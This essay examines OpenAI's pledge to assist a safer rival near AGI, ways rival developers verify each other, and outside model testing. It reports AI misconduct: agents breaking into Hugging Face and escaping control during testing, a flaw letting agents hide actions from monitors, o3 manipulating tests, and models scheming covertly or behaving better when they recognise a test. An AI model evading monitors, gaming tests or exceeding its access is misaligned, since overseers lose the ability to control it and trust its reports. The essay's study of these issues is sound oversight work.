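A project that deserves trust when OpenAI agrees to assist it may change after it gets the help. Anthropic, which some people would consider an obvious candidate for that help, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI has also revised its commitments. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that the word "safely" was missing from the mission in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, although the company maintains that the new wording serves the same goal. A single project with two companies' best people and machines would also have fewer rivals able to check it.

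The case-by-case agreements are the best answer to this worry. OpenAI could ask for seats on the leader's board, outside inspections, or the right to withdraw its staff if the project relaxed its precautions. OpenAI staff who joined the project would also see its work from the inside. However, OpenAI would be negotiating with a project that expected to win anyway and might not need its help much.

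Recognising when the promise takes effect is at least as hard. OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem in their commercial contract, under which Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how they tried to settle when that would be. According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they rewrote the deal so that payments no longer depended on technological progress, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

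Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried for almost seven years to define when AGI had arrived, and then gave up. Under the assist clause, OpenAI would have to forecast when a competitor will get there, which is harder, especially since competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

Still, the forecast can be rough, because OpenAI only has to decide whether the rival's chance of success is above or below one half. For a project far behind or far ahead, the answer may be obvious. The Charter also doesn't name a judge, and the 2025 expert panel could serve as a template for one. A panel with access to several companies' unreleased models would know more than any one of those companies.

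### Keeping the promise

Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. The 2025 open letter Not For Private Gain raised a similar worry about the assist clause, warning that even if OpenAI's proposed new company announced that it would honour the commitment, it "could easily abandon" the commitment without a reason connected to the mission.

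Some evidence points the other way. Zico Kolter chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back OpenAI's models. He testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report by the same campaign, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI also paused training in September 2026, though it described the pause as a competitive disadvantage.

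OpenAI's willingness to accept a few weeks' delay is weak evidence that it would honor the assist clause. A company that delays a model still has the model, but under the clause OpenAI would give up its place in the race, perhaps for good, and strengthen the company that took it.

OpenAI would also have to give up the most when keeping its promise would do the most good. If it is just behind the leader, its withdrawal would relieve the leader of most of the pressure, but OpenAI would give up nearly an even chance of winning. OpenAI would lose little by stopping if the leader were far ahead, but the leader would then already have time to be careful.

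### Hard cases

By Epoch AI's count, the typical lead in AI up to mid-2026 lasted about seven weeks. Suppose that a rival has an even chance of reaching AGI within two years, that OpenAI needs seven weeks longer for the same chance, and that each developer's chance of success in any given week stays constant. The rival would then finish first only about 52% of the time. Even with a one-year lead, the figure would be 60%. OpenAI could honestly say both that the rival's chance was better than even and that it could not tell who was ahead. The broader reading of "before we do" would require OpenAI to stop on very weak evidence, while the narrower one would let it continue.

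OpenAI's promise is written for one project, but two rivals could be close to building AGI at once. Suppose that rival A has a capability of 1.0, rival B has 0.9 and OpenAI has 0.6, all with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of one another. The risk is 90%, because A leads by only 0.1. Help worth 0.2 from OpenAI would widen A's lead to 0.3 and cut the risk to 70%. The same help to B would put B ahead by 0.1 and leave the risk at 90%. Help worth 0.1 to B would produce a tie, in which neither rival takes any precautions. This favours helping the leading project even if the one behind is a little more careful by temperament, which is an uncomfortable result for a promise based on values. It would be best for all three to join, but OpenAI would then need the consent of both rivals.

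**Each side thinks it is the safer one.** Anthropic's share prospectus presents the company as the best placed to deal with AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If two companies made the same promise and each thought the other wasn't careful enough to qualify, neither would stop competing, and both could claim to have kept their word. The 2025 open letter asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI considered the other leading companies not aligned with its mission, and why.

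An outside judge might not side with OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed before safety, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims at the start of a case.

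Anthropic has weak points too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI. The two companies could agree on a judge before either knows who will be ahead. Once one of them is clearly leading, it has no reason to accept one.

The clause covers any "project", which could include one run by a government. The 2025 letter suggested that if OpenAI thought it essential for the United States to reach AGI before China, it could give its resources to another American company or to the US government instead of competing. A government might keep its project secret, so OpenAI might not know how close it was to AGI. Helping one state obtain AGI could also conflict with the commitment not to concentrate power. If the project belonged to a foreign government,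 OpenAI would be unlikely to call it value-aligned, and its own government would probably forbid the help.

### From the Microsoft deal to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI repeated the promise in March 2019, when it created its capped-profit company, and said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that July and became the preferred partner for selling its technology. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the terms also gave Microsoft the power to block mergers, and that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, objected because he had wanted to protect the assist clause. If so, OpenAI accepted a possible veto on mergers a few months after saying it was willing to merge, though it could still have helped a rival in other ways.

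Microsoft's rights to the technology were another obstacle. As late as October 2025, the two companies described these rights as exclusive until AGI, so OpenAI probably could not have given its models to a competitor without Microsoft's agreement. The licence has been non-exclusive since April 2026, which makes such assistance easier.

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the clause as one of the features that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. He described it as being about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development.

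In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters and others reported that the directors had asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about replacing him and possibly merging the two companies, and that Amodei had declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival, but the directors were acting in a dispute over Altman's leadership. They did not invoke the clause or find that Anthropic was close to AGI. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. A board that tried to invoke the assist clause could face the same revolt, and it would have little to offer a rival if its staff left.

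OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The 2025 open letter included a table of safeguards at risk, which listed the future of the assist clause as "Unknown". The letter also noted that Altman had once described the freedom to stop and assist another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control. After negotiations with the attorneys general, the nonprofit kept control, and a comparison published by Not For Private Gain in November 2025 lists the commitment as surviving with the rest of the Charter.

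How firmly the promise survives depends on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its fourth point requires the new public benefit corporation to publish the Charter and describes the Charter as the principles that the corporation "will use" to carry out the mission. In its 2026 report, Not For Private Gain interprets this as a duty to adopt the Charter, but the literal duty is only to publish it. However, the Attorney General relied on the description when he agreed not to object to the restructuring, so he could argue that OpenAI had misled him if it abandoned the promise. A San Francisco court would hear that dispute.

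OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain actions, including a change in the corporation's mission or a change of control. These do not include editing the Charter, so OpenAI could rewrite the clause without warning him, although it would then have to defend the change.

Other parts of the agreement could help a board that wanted to keep the promise. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore couldn't refuse to help a rival because of the cost to investors if helping counted as a safety matter, but they would have to weigh that cost if it counted as an ordinary business decision. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two, according to the 2026 Not For Private Gain report. The nonprofit would also have to approve any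 sale of the corporation's main assets, so it could approve or block a merger with a rival.

The people who would make these decisions have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The review also describes evidence from the Musk trial about contracts between OpenAI and companies in which its executives or directors held stakes. That evidence did not concern the assist clause, but some of the same people could lose a great deal of money if OpenAI handed the lead to a rival.

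### The 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI on 26 April 2026, lists five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing with anyone. In the closest passage, under resilience, OpenAI expects "periods" of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further with its work.

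The new passage differs greatly from the 2018 promise, since it states only an expectation rather than a commitment. In 2018 OpenAI would have stopped its own attempt for good, or at least for as long as the agreement lasted, but now it would continue once the problem was solved. One advantage of the new passage is that it could apply to several developers at once without requiring anyone to pick a winner.

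OpenAI's Charter stayed online after the company published new principles that omitted the commitment. Willison, writing the day after the new principles appeared, described the Charter's text as unchanged since at least March 2019. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore went too far in treating the omission, which the article set against OpenAI's growing rivalry with Anthropic, as the end of the commitment. But OpenAI did not explain how the two documents relate, although Altman promised in the post on the new principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that its work was guided by the five new principles.

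OpenAI's ideas about competition have also moved away from the clause. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that Altman proposed to counter concentrated power by giving everybody access to AI, and that he did not suggest having many competing providers. By 30 November the company was praising competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They want an industry in which "many companies can succeed" (quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*) and common standards that every developer must meet before passing each successive level of capability.

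Common standards are a different answer to the fear that OpenAI described in 2018. The assist clause reduces the number of racers and gives the winner more time, while common standards keep everyone in the race but change it so that nobody gains by skipping a check. They also spare OpenAI from naming a worthier rival and avoid giving one project so much power. But they need the agreement of the other developers, and perhaps of governments, while OpenAI could act on the assist clause with the consent of a single rival, if competition law allowed it.

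### Has the moment come?

By September 2026 someone could argue that the triggering condition already held. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports, citing Axios, that Brockman ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. If AGI is here or very near, and several companies are almost level, at least one of OpenAI's rivals probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years.

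Brockman's remark is poor support for this argument. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI reached it first and no rival came close "before we do". He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which no one could test. Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials did not show how Astra meets the Charter's definition. The materials left out results from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Even a high score on that test would not have shown that a system could do whole jobs over months.

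The argument is stronger without Brockman, because it then requires only that a careful rival have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI before OpenAI and by late 2028. Someone who expects AGI that soon and considers Anthropic both ahead and well-intentioned could reasonably believe the condition is met. But each of those judgements is contested. The leading company changes every couple of months, and OpenAI's own models are among the strongest. OpenAI has not acknowledged that any rival qualifies. The claim that OpenAI is already breaking its promise is therefore unproven, and the promise's vague wording would make it very hard to prove.

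In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. The request was reasonable, because OpenAI had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it in its new principles. To keep the promise, OpenAI would need at least a way to assess rivals' progress, a person or panel to decide when to act on it, and draft terms for an agreement.

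OpenAI may also have to clarify its position soon because it has filed papers that would allow it to sell shares to the public, as it announced in June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). Investors would want to know whether the company might one day stop competing and give its resources to a rival. When the filing becomes public, its list of risks should show whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise.

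## How rival developers can come to trust each other

A promise like OpenAI's assist clause reduces the pressure on a rival only if the rival believes it. Askell and colleagues use "trust" to mean the expectation that a rival will cooperate. Transparency is how much a company reveals about its plans and actions, and it can lower trust as well as raise it. If a company admits it has cut its safety tests, for example, its rivals will trust it less. Verification means that someone outside the company checks its statements against evidence.

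Evidence does little to build trust unless a careless company would struggle to produce it. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If all careful companies publish safety principles, and so do 90% of careless ones, the rival's principles should raise the developer's confidence that the rival is careful from 50% to only about 53%. If 90% of careful companies would pass an outside audit, but only 30% of careless ones would, a pass should raise that confidence from 50% to 75%.

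### Spirals, mistakes and small steps

When companies move in turn, a company's choice also affects what its rival does next. Askell and colleagues therefore treat trust in this case as the chance that the rival will match the company's choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect. With the earlier payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection), a company whose rival matches its choice with probability m gets 3m on average from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting. Cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. When the companies chose only once and at the same time, no amount of trust was enough to make cooperating better.

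Rivals can match a company's choice only if they can see it, so a company that wants cooperation has a selfish reason to let others check its conduct. Askell and colleagues expect companies to pay more for credible ways to show that they intend to cooperate.

Distrust can spread even when no one has cheated. If one company hears a false rumour that its rival has shortened its tests, it may shorten its own. The rival sees this, trusts the company less and actually shortens its tests, which seems to confirm the rumour. Trust can spread in the same way, with one company's audit encouraging the next company to accept one.

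Forgiveness can stop a mistake from turning into a race. Suppose two companies each copy the other's last move, and one mistakes the other's careful decision for a careless one. It retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they carry on until another mistake interrupts them. If each forgives an apparent breach one time in four, the exchange ends after three retaliations on average. But too much forgiveness encourages cheating. With the payoffs above, a company that cheats once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if its rival retaliates, so it comes out ahead on average by cheating occasionally if the rival forgives more than one breach in three.

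The payoffs also show why Askell and colleagues prefer companies to open up gradually. If two companies agree to open their work to each other in a single step, a company that receives the other's information and keeps its own secret gets 5 instead of 3, and the other has nothing left to withhold. If they share in ten equal steps, each with a tenth of the payoffs, cheating at the first step gains 0.2. But if the other company then stops sharing, the cheat gets 0.1 instead of 0.3 at each of the nine remaining steps, a loss of 1.8.

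When two companies share information in ten steps, the temptation to cheat returns near the end, because after the tenth step neither can respond to cheating by withholding the next piece. If both know which step is the last, each may expect the other to cheat there, which weakens the reason to cooperate in earlier steps. Companies that keep building new models may never reach an obvious last step. A harder problem is that some information, such as the idea behind a breakthrough, is difficult to disclose in parts.

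Sharing information also does little good if nobody can tell whether it is true. Askell and colleagues point to autonomous weapons, where some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring others as a reason not to accept strict rules.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own, and critics had begun to accuse companies of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from this problem. The report has 59 authors and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. It compares AI with aviation, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

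Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement that could be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. They do not require mathematical proof. Among other things, they want developers to be able to tell whether competitors will follow best practices or cut corners, and cooperation depends on the answer. They also use "trust" more narrowly than the 2019 paper, to mean evidence-based confidence in a company's claims. A developer might trust a rival in this sense but not in the 2019 paper's, for example if it believes the rival's open statement that it will defect.

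The report recommends ten mechanisms. The first four are institutional, the next three are software and the last three are hardware.

| Mechanism | What an outsider could check | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Whether a company tested for safety, security or bias as it says | Someone has to pay, and auditors need to see trade secrets |
| Red team exercises, in which staff or outsiders attack a system to find its flaws | Whether a company looks for ways to break or misuse its systems | Few developers had the expertise, and teams that share methods may all miss the same flaws |
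| Bias and safety bounties | Whether strangers can find flaws when a company pays them to look | Badly designed rewards draw people to the wrong problems |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Whether a company notices and admits its failures | The company that shares gets the bad publicity, while everyone learns |
| Audit trails, or logs of how people built and ran a system | What led to an accident, or who approved a step | Logs have to be complete and hard to alter without slowing the work too much |
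| Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs | Whether a system works in the way its developer says | An explanation can be clear and wrong |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Whether a developer can see or leak personal data | More computing and, in some cases, a worse model |
| Secure hardware | Whether data and models stay protected while a chip uses them | Industry has to develop the chips or agree on how to use existing ones |
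| High-precision compute measurement | How much computing power a project used | A laboratory has to account for a whole project in great detail |
| Computing power for academics | Whether a company's results hold up when others try to repeat them | Governments have to pay for the machines |

Auditing is the method most relevant to rivals, because an auditor can examine secrets that a company would never show a competitor. In the arrangements Brundage and colleagues describe, a public body with the power to punish could conduct audits, government agencies could audit one another, private experts could audit companies, or a company could audit itself and publish some of the results. They recommend only a task force to study the options, since nobody had settled how to audit an AI system or who should pay. If the audited company pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The auditor's interest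 in keeping a reputation for honesty may counteract this, as it does in accounting, where firms prefer to hire auditors whom others believe.

Incident sharing is a small collective action problem because every developer would benefit from reading about the others' failures but would rather not publish its own. The report's solution is a neutral organisation that collects accounts under a confidentiality agreement and removes the names. That should work well in an industry with hundreds of companies, but less well among the leading AI developers, who are so few that a reader could often guess which company an incident concerned.

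Several of the mechanisms depend on others. An auditor investigating an accident needs logs, and a company that wants to share a sensitive model with an auditor may first need encryption that lets the auditor run the model but not copy it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that verification alone cannot ensure responsible development, because some important claims cannot be verified and companies still need a reason to behave well.

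Outside testing of models before release has become fairly common. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities including deception, cyber attack and laboratory planning.

### "We tested it before release"

A claim of this kind is true only if the testers had the model that the public later received, their tests suited the danger, they had enough time, and the company was ready to act on a bad result. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 shows how far outsiders can check each of these conditions.

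In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs helped check its models for key risks, and that outside assessors received both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. This is good evidence that outside testing took place, because the assessors can confirm it. Developers could also let testers check whether the version they tested is the one released, by computing a short digital fingerprint of the model's file that testers can compare with the fingerprint of the released version.

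The evidence on testing time is less favourable. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had less time to test o3 than earlier models such as o1. It expected that o3 would have performed better with more testing effort, and it noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests in its favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Even a short test provides some evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a hurried test would detect the ability half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. If a thorough test would detect it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 2%. After either test, a company could truthfully say that it had tested for the ability and found nothing, so a rival needs to know how long the testers had and what they were free to try.

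The last part is the hardest to check, because only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it would have postponed o3 if the results had been worse, and even those might not. METR said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage risk.

### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This result concerns knowledge of how strong each team is, so it may not conflict with the points above. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

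Their model shows how teams could gain from knowing each other's safety conduct as well as their capabilities. If two teams have known capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level in the race is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. The expected payoffs are 0.25 for the leader and 0.05 for the second team. Both would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, which would cut the risk to zero and raise their payoffs to 1 and 0.2. But the second team could break the agreement by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8. It would then win the race and expect a payoff of nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2.

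If the leader can check the second team's precautions and go back to racing when it finds a breach, cheating would leave the second team with a payoff of about 0.05, so it does better to keep the agreement. Knowledge of capabilities makes this race dangerous, but the teams can stop racing if they can learn whether the agreement is being kept.

A company can lose by committing to precautions when its rival does not. If the leader publicly committed to full precautions and the second team promised nothing, the second team would cut its precautions just enough to win. The risk would fall from 75% to about 20%, making everyone else safer, but the leader's payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.16. A leader that cared only about its own payoff would wait for the other team to make the same commitment.

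Safety information is often hard to separate from competitive information, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures how capable a model is. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it was giving a safety warning and also telling its competitors how good the model was. Similarly, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models could give regulators a reason for caution and competitors a reason to hurry.

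An intermediary can help rival developers learn something about the general level of risk without seeing each other's secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one, which contained only the confidential details that the participants had approved. However, a company can withhold approval for details that would lower its rivals' trust.

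Companies can share some information about their conduct while revealing very little about how good their models are. For example, a company could disclose that an outside body can delay its releases, or that it waits two weeks after training before using a model internally. Companies that want to build trust without provoking a race would do well to start with disclosures like these.

### Hotlines and an exchange of tests

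In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures. The term comes from the Cold War, when rival states set up hotlines and gave notice of military exercises so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, propose six measures for AI:

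- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- documents that describe a model's uses and limits
- marks that identify content made by AI
- joint red teaming and crisis exercises
- shared datasets and tests

The workshop was mainly about security between states, but several of the measures would also suit companies. A hotline, for example, lets a company ask a rival what happened before retaliating. This helps when the main danger is a misunderstanding, though it doesn't provide proof of the rival's conduct.

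In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to verification, each running its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI said it tested whether a model gives some instructions priority over others, whether users can talk it out of its safety training (jailbreaking), how often it invents facts, and whether it schemes, meaning that it hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Both companies switched off some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

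Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). OpenAI found that Claude respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well against jailbreaking. Claude's results on scheming were very good or very bad, depending on the test. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*).

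These findings are fairly credible because some of them went against the publishing company's interests. Anthropic, for example, had no commercial reason to praise o3. Each company may have softened its criticism because it knew the other was about to publish too, but both still reported faults.

The exercise carried little risk for either company. The models were already public, so neither company learned much about the other's plans, and neither had to go first. But the tests only measured how finished models behave in artificial situations, which Anthropic distinguished from ordinary use (VentureBeat). They didn't show how carefully either company had trained its models, how long it had tested them, or what it was building next. GPT-5 was not available during the testing, so the results were already somewhat out of date when they appeared.

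Anthropic still gave a good reason to repeat the exercise. These tests can be designed in so many ways that no single team can try them all, so a competitor is likely to find faults that the developer's own staff have missed. The two companies also published safety results together despite a business dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

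### Assessors inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into the company to study its system for monitoring agents. They worked there from 21 July to 11 August, accompanied by OpenAI staff and using company devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose the cuts (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

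In September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the access its own employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
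| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers use Goodfire's own software, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and will publish what they find |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

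ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But OpenAI largely decides what that access covers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

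In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She says interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

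Time matters as much as access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below people's. Apollo's four months should let its staff read more of the evidence themselves.

The publication rules for Apollo are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. The right makes the reports much more useful to a rival, because if Apollo had to keep quiet about removals, the rival couldn't tell whether a clean report meant that Apollo had found nothing or that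 OpenAI had cut what it found.

The rule for what employees say is stricter. Apollo cannot publish an employee's remark unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the employee said.

OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Cooling-off periods usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assesses, or to a competitor. They also address companies' fear, reported by CNA, that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The larger conflict is that an assessor that hopes to work with OpenAI again needs its consent. Goodfire is closest to being a supplier, since it will help OpenAI's researchers debug their models with its own product. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which gives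 it useful knowledge of the company and some reason to stay on good terms.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but concludes, it seems rightly, that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. METR wrote in October that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, and OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. The gap between the pledge and the programme could lower trust. Still, competitors will learn more about OpenAI's conduct from these reports than they could have from any earlier company's published principles.

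### What nobody can check yet

Claims that something is absent are hard to check. An assessor can confirm that a company reported three incidents but not that there were only three. Brundage and colleagues make this point about incident sharing, which is evidence that a company admits some failures but not that it admits all of them.

Claims that a model is safe are also hard to trust, partly because the model may behave differently when tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research report that training reduced covert actions by o3 in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They caution that a model may behave better because it has learned to recognise a test. The results also depend on whether researchers can trust the model's written reasoning. A company could therefore report its tests honestly and still be wrong about how its model behaves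 outside them.

Assessors also see only the work they know about, so a company could show them one training run and hide another. Exact measurement of computing power might help, because an auditor who knew how much computing a company had and how much its declared projects had used could ask about the difference. None of OpenAI's four assessors has announced such a check.

Promises about the future are the hardest to check. No document or test available today can establish that a company will delay a model next year, or that OpenAI would assist a rival that was about to build AGI. Outsiders can, however, check whether a company would face serious consequences for breaking a promise. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking at the company's incentives, including its legal structure and any binding commitments. By that standard, competitors should trust a safety pledge more if a regulator can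 enforce it in court than if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

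## The 2022 joint recommendation on deploying language models

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended seven practices to any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. The three companies were selling similar products to the same kinds of customer, and they wrote the recommendations jointly, whereas OpenAI had written its Charter alone and its own researchers wrote the 2019 paper. The companies addressed problems they already had, such as spam, biased output and the working conditions of people who label data, and did not mention AGI or racing.

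### Why API companies wrote it

All three companies sold language models through an API. A Cohere employee wrote in Hacklines' *Applying massive language models in the real world with Cohere* that the company's founders included former members of Google Brain, a Google research group, and people who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models.

An API lets the seller cut off customers who abuse a model, so each company had to decide which uses to forbid. The three also had reasons to want similar rules, since a spammer turned away by one could open an account with another, and a scandal at one could make customers and governments distrust them all.

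In 2021, the year before the joint recommendation, Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic wrote that developers at the cutting edge had a "unique ability and responsibility to set norms", according to Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022).

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022), published by OpenAI three months before the joint recommendation, describes what the company learned from almost two years of selling access to its models. OpenAI had expected people to use the models for political disinformation and malicious software. It caught and stopped hundreds of actors, but many of them had other aims, such as producing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the models' outputs because it feared people would generate long misleading articles, but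 a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

Brundage and his colleagues also reported that safety work sometimes brings commercial benefits. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, for research on long-term safety, but customers strongly preferred it. Limits on how fast a customer could send requests, meant to stop spam, also helped honest customers control their spending. A company has reason to do such work whatever its rivals do. Other precautions bring no such benefits, and OpenAI warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, which would delay profits.

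OpenAI added that it was discussing many of these issues with other companies that deployed language models, which it did not name but which presumably included Cohere and AI21 Labs. Several practices in the June recommendation match the concerns from March, including enforcement against misuse, publication of lessons and care for labellers.

### The seven practices

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends, under the heading "Prohibit misuse", that providers publish usage guidelines and terms of use that forbid material harm, for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The guidelines should name the fields that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. The document doesn't list any such fields, so each provider would have to choose them itself.

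The companies suggest that providers enforce these rules with rate limits, content filters, approval of each application before it goes live, and monitoring for unusual activity. Enforcement takes software and staff, and waiting for approval delays honest customers as well as dishonest ones. The companies hoped their advice would also help developers who give out copies of their models, but those developers cannot limit or monitor how people use those copies.

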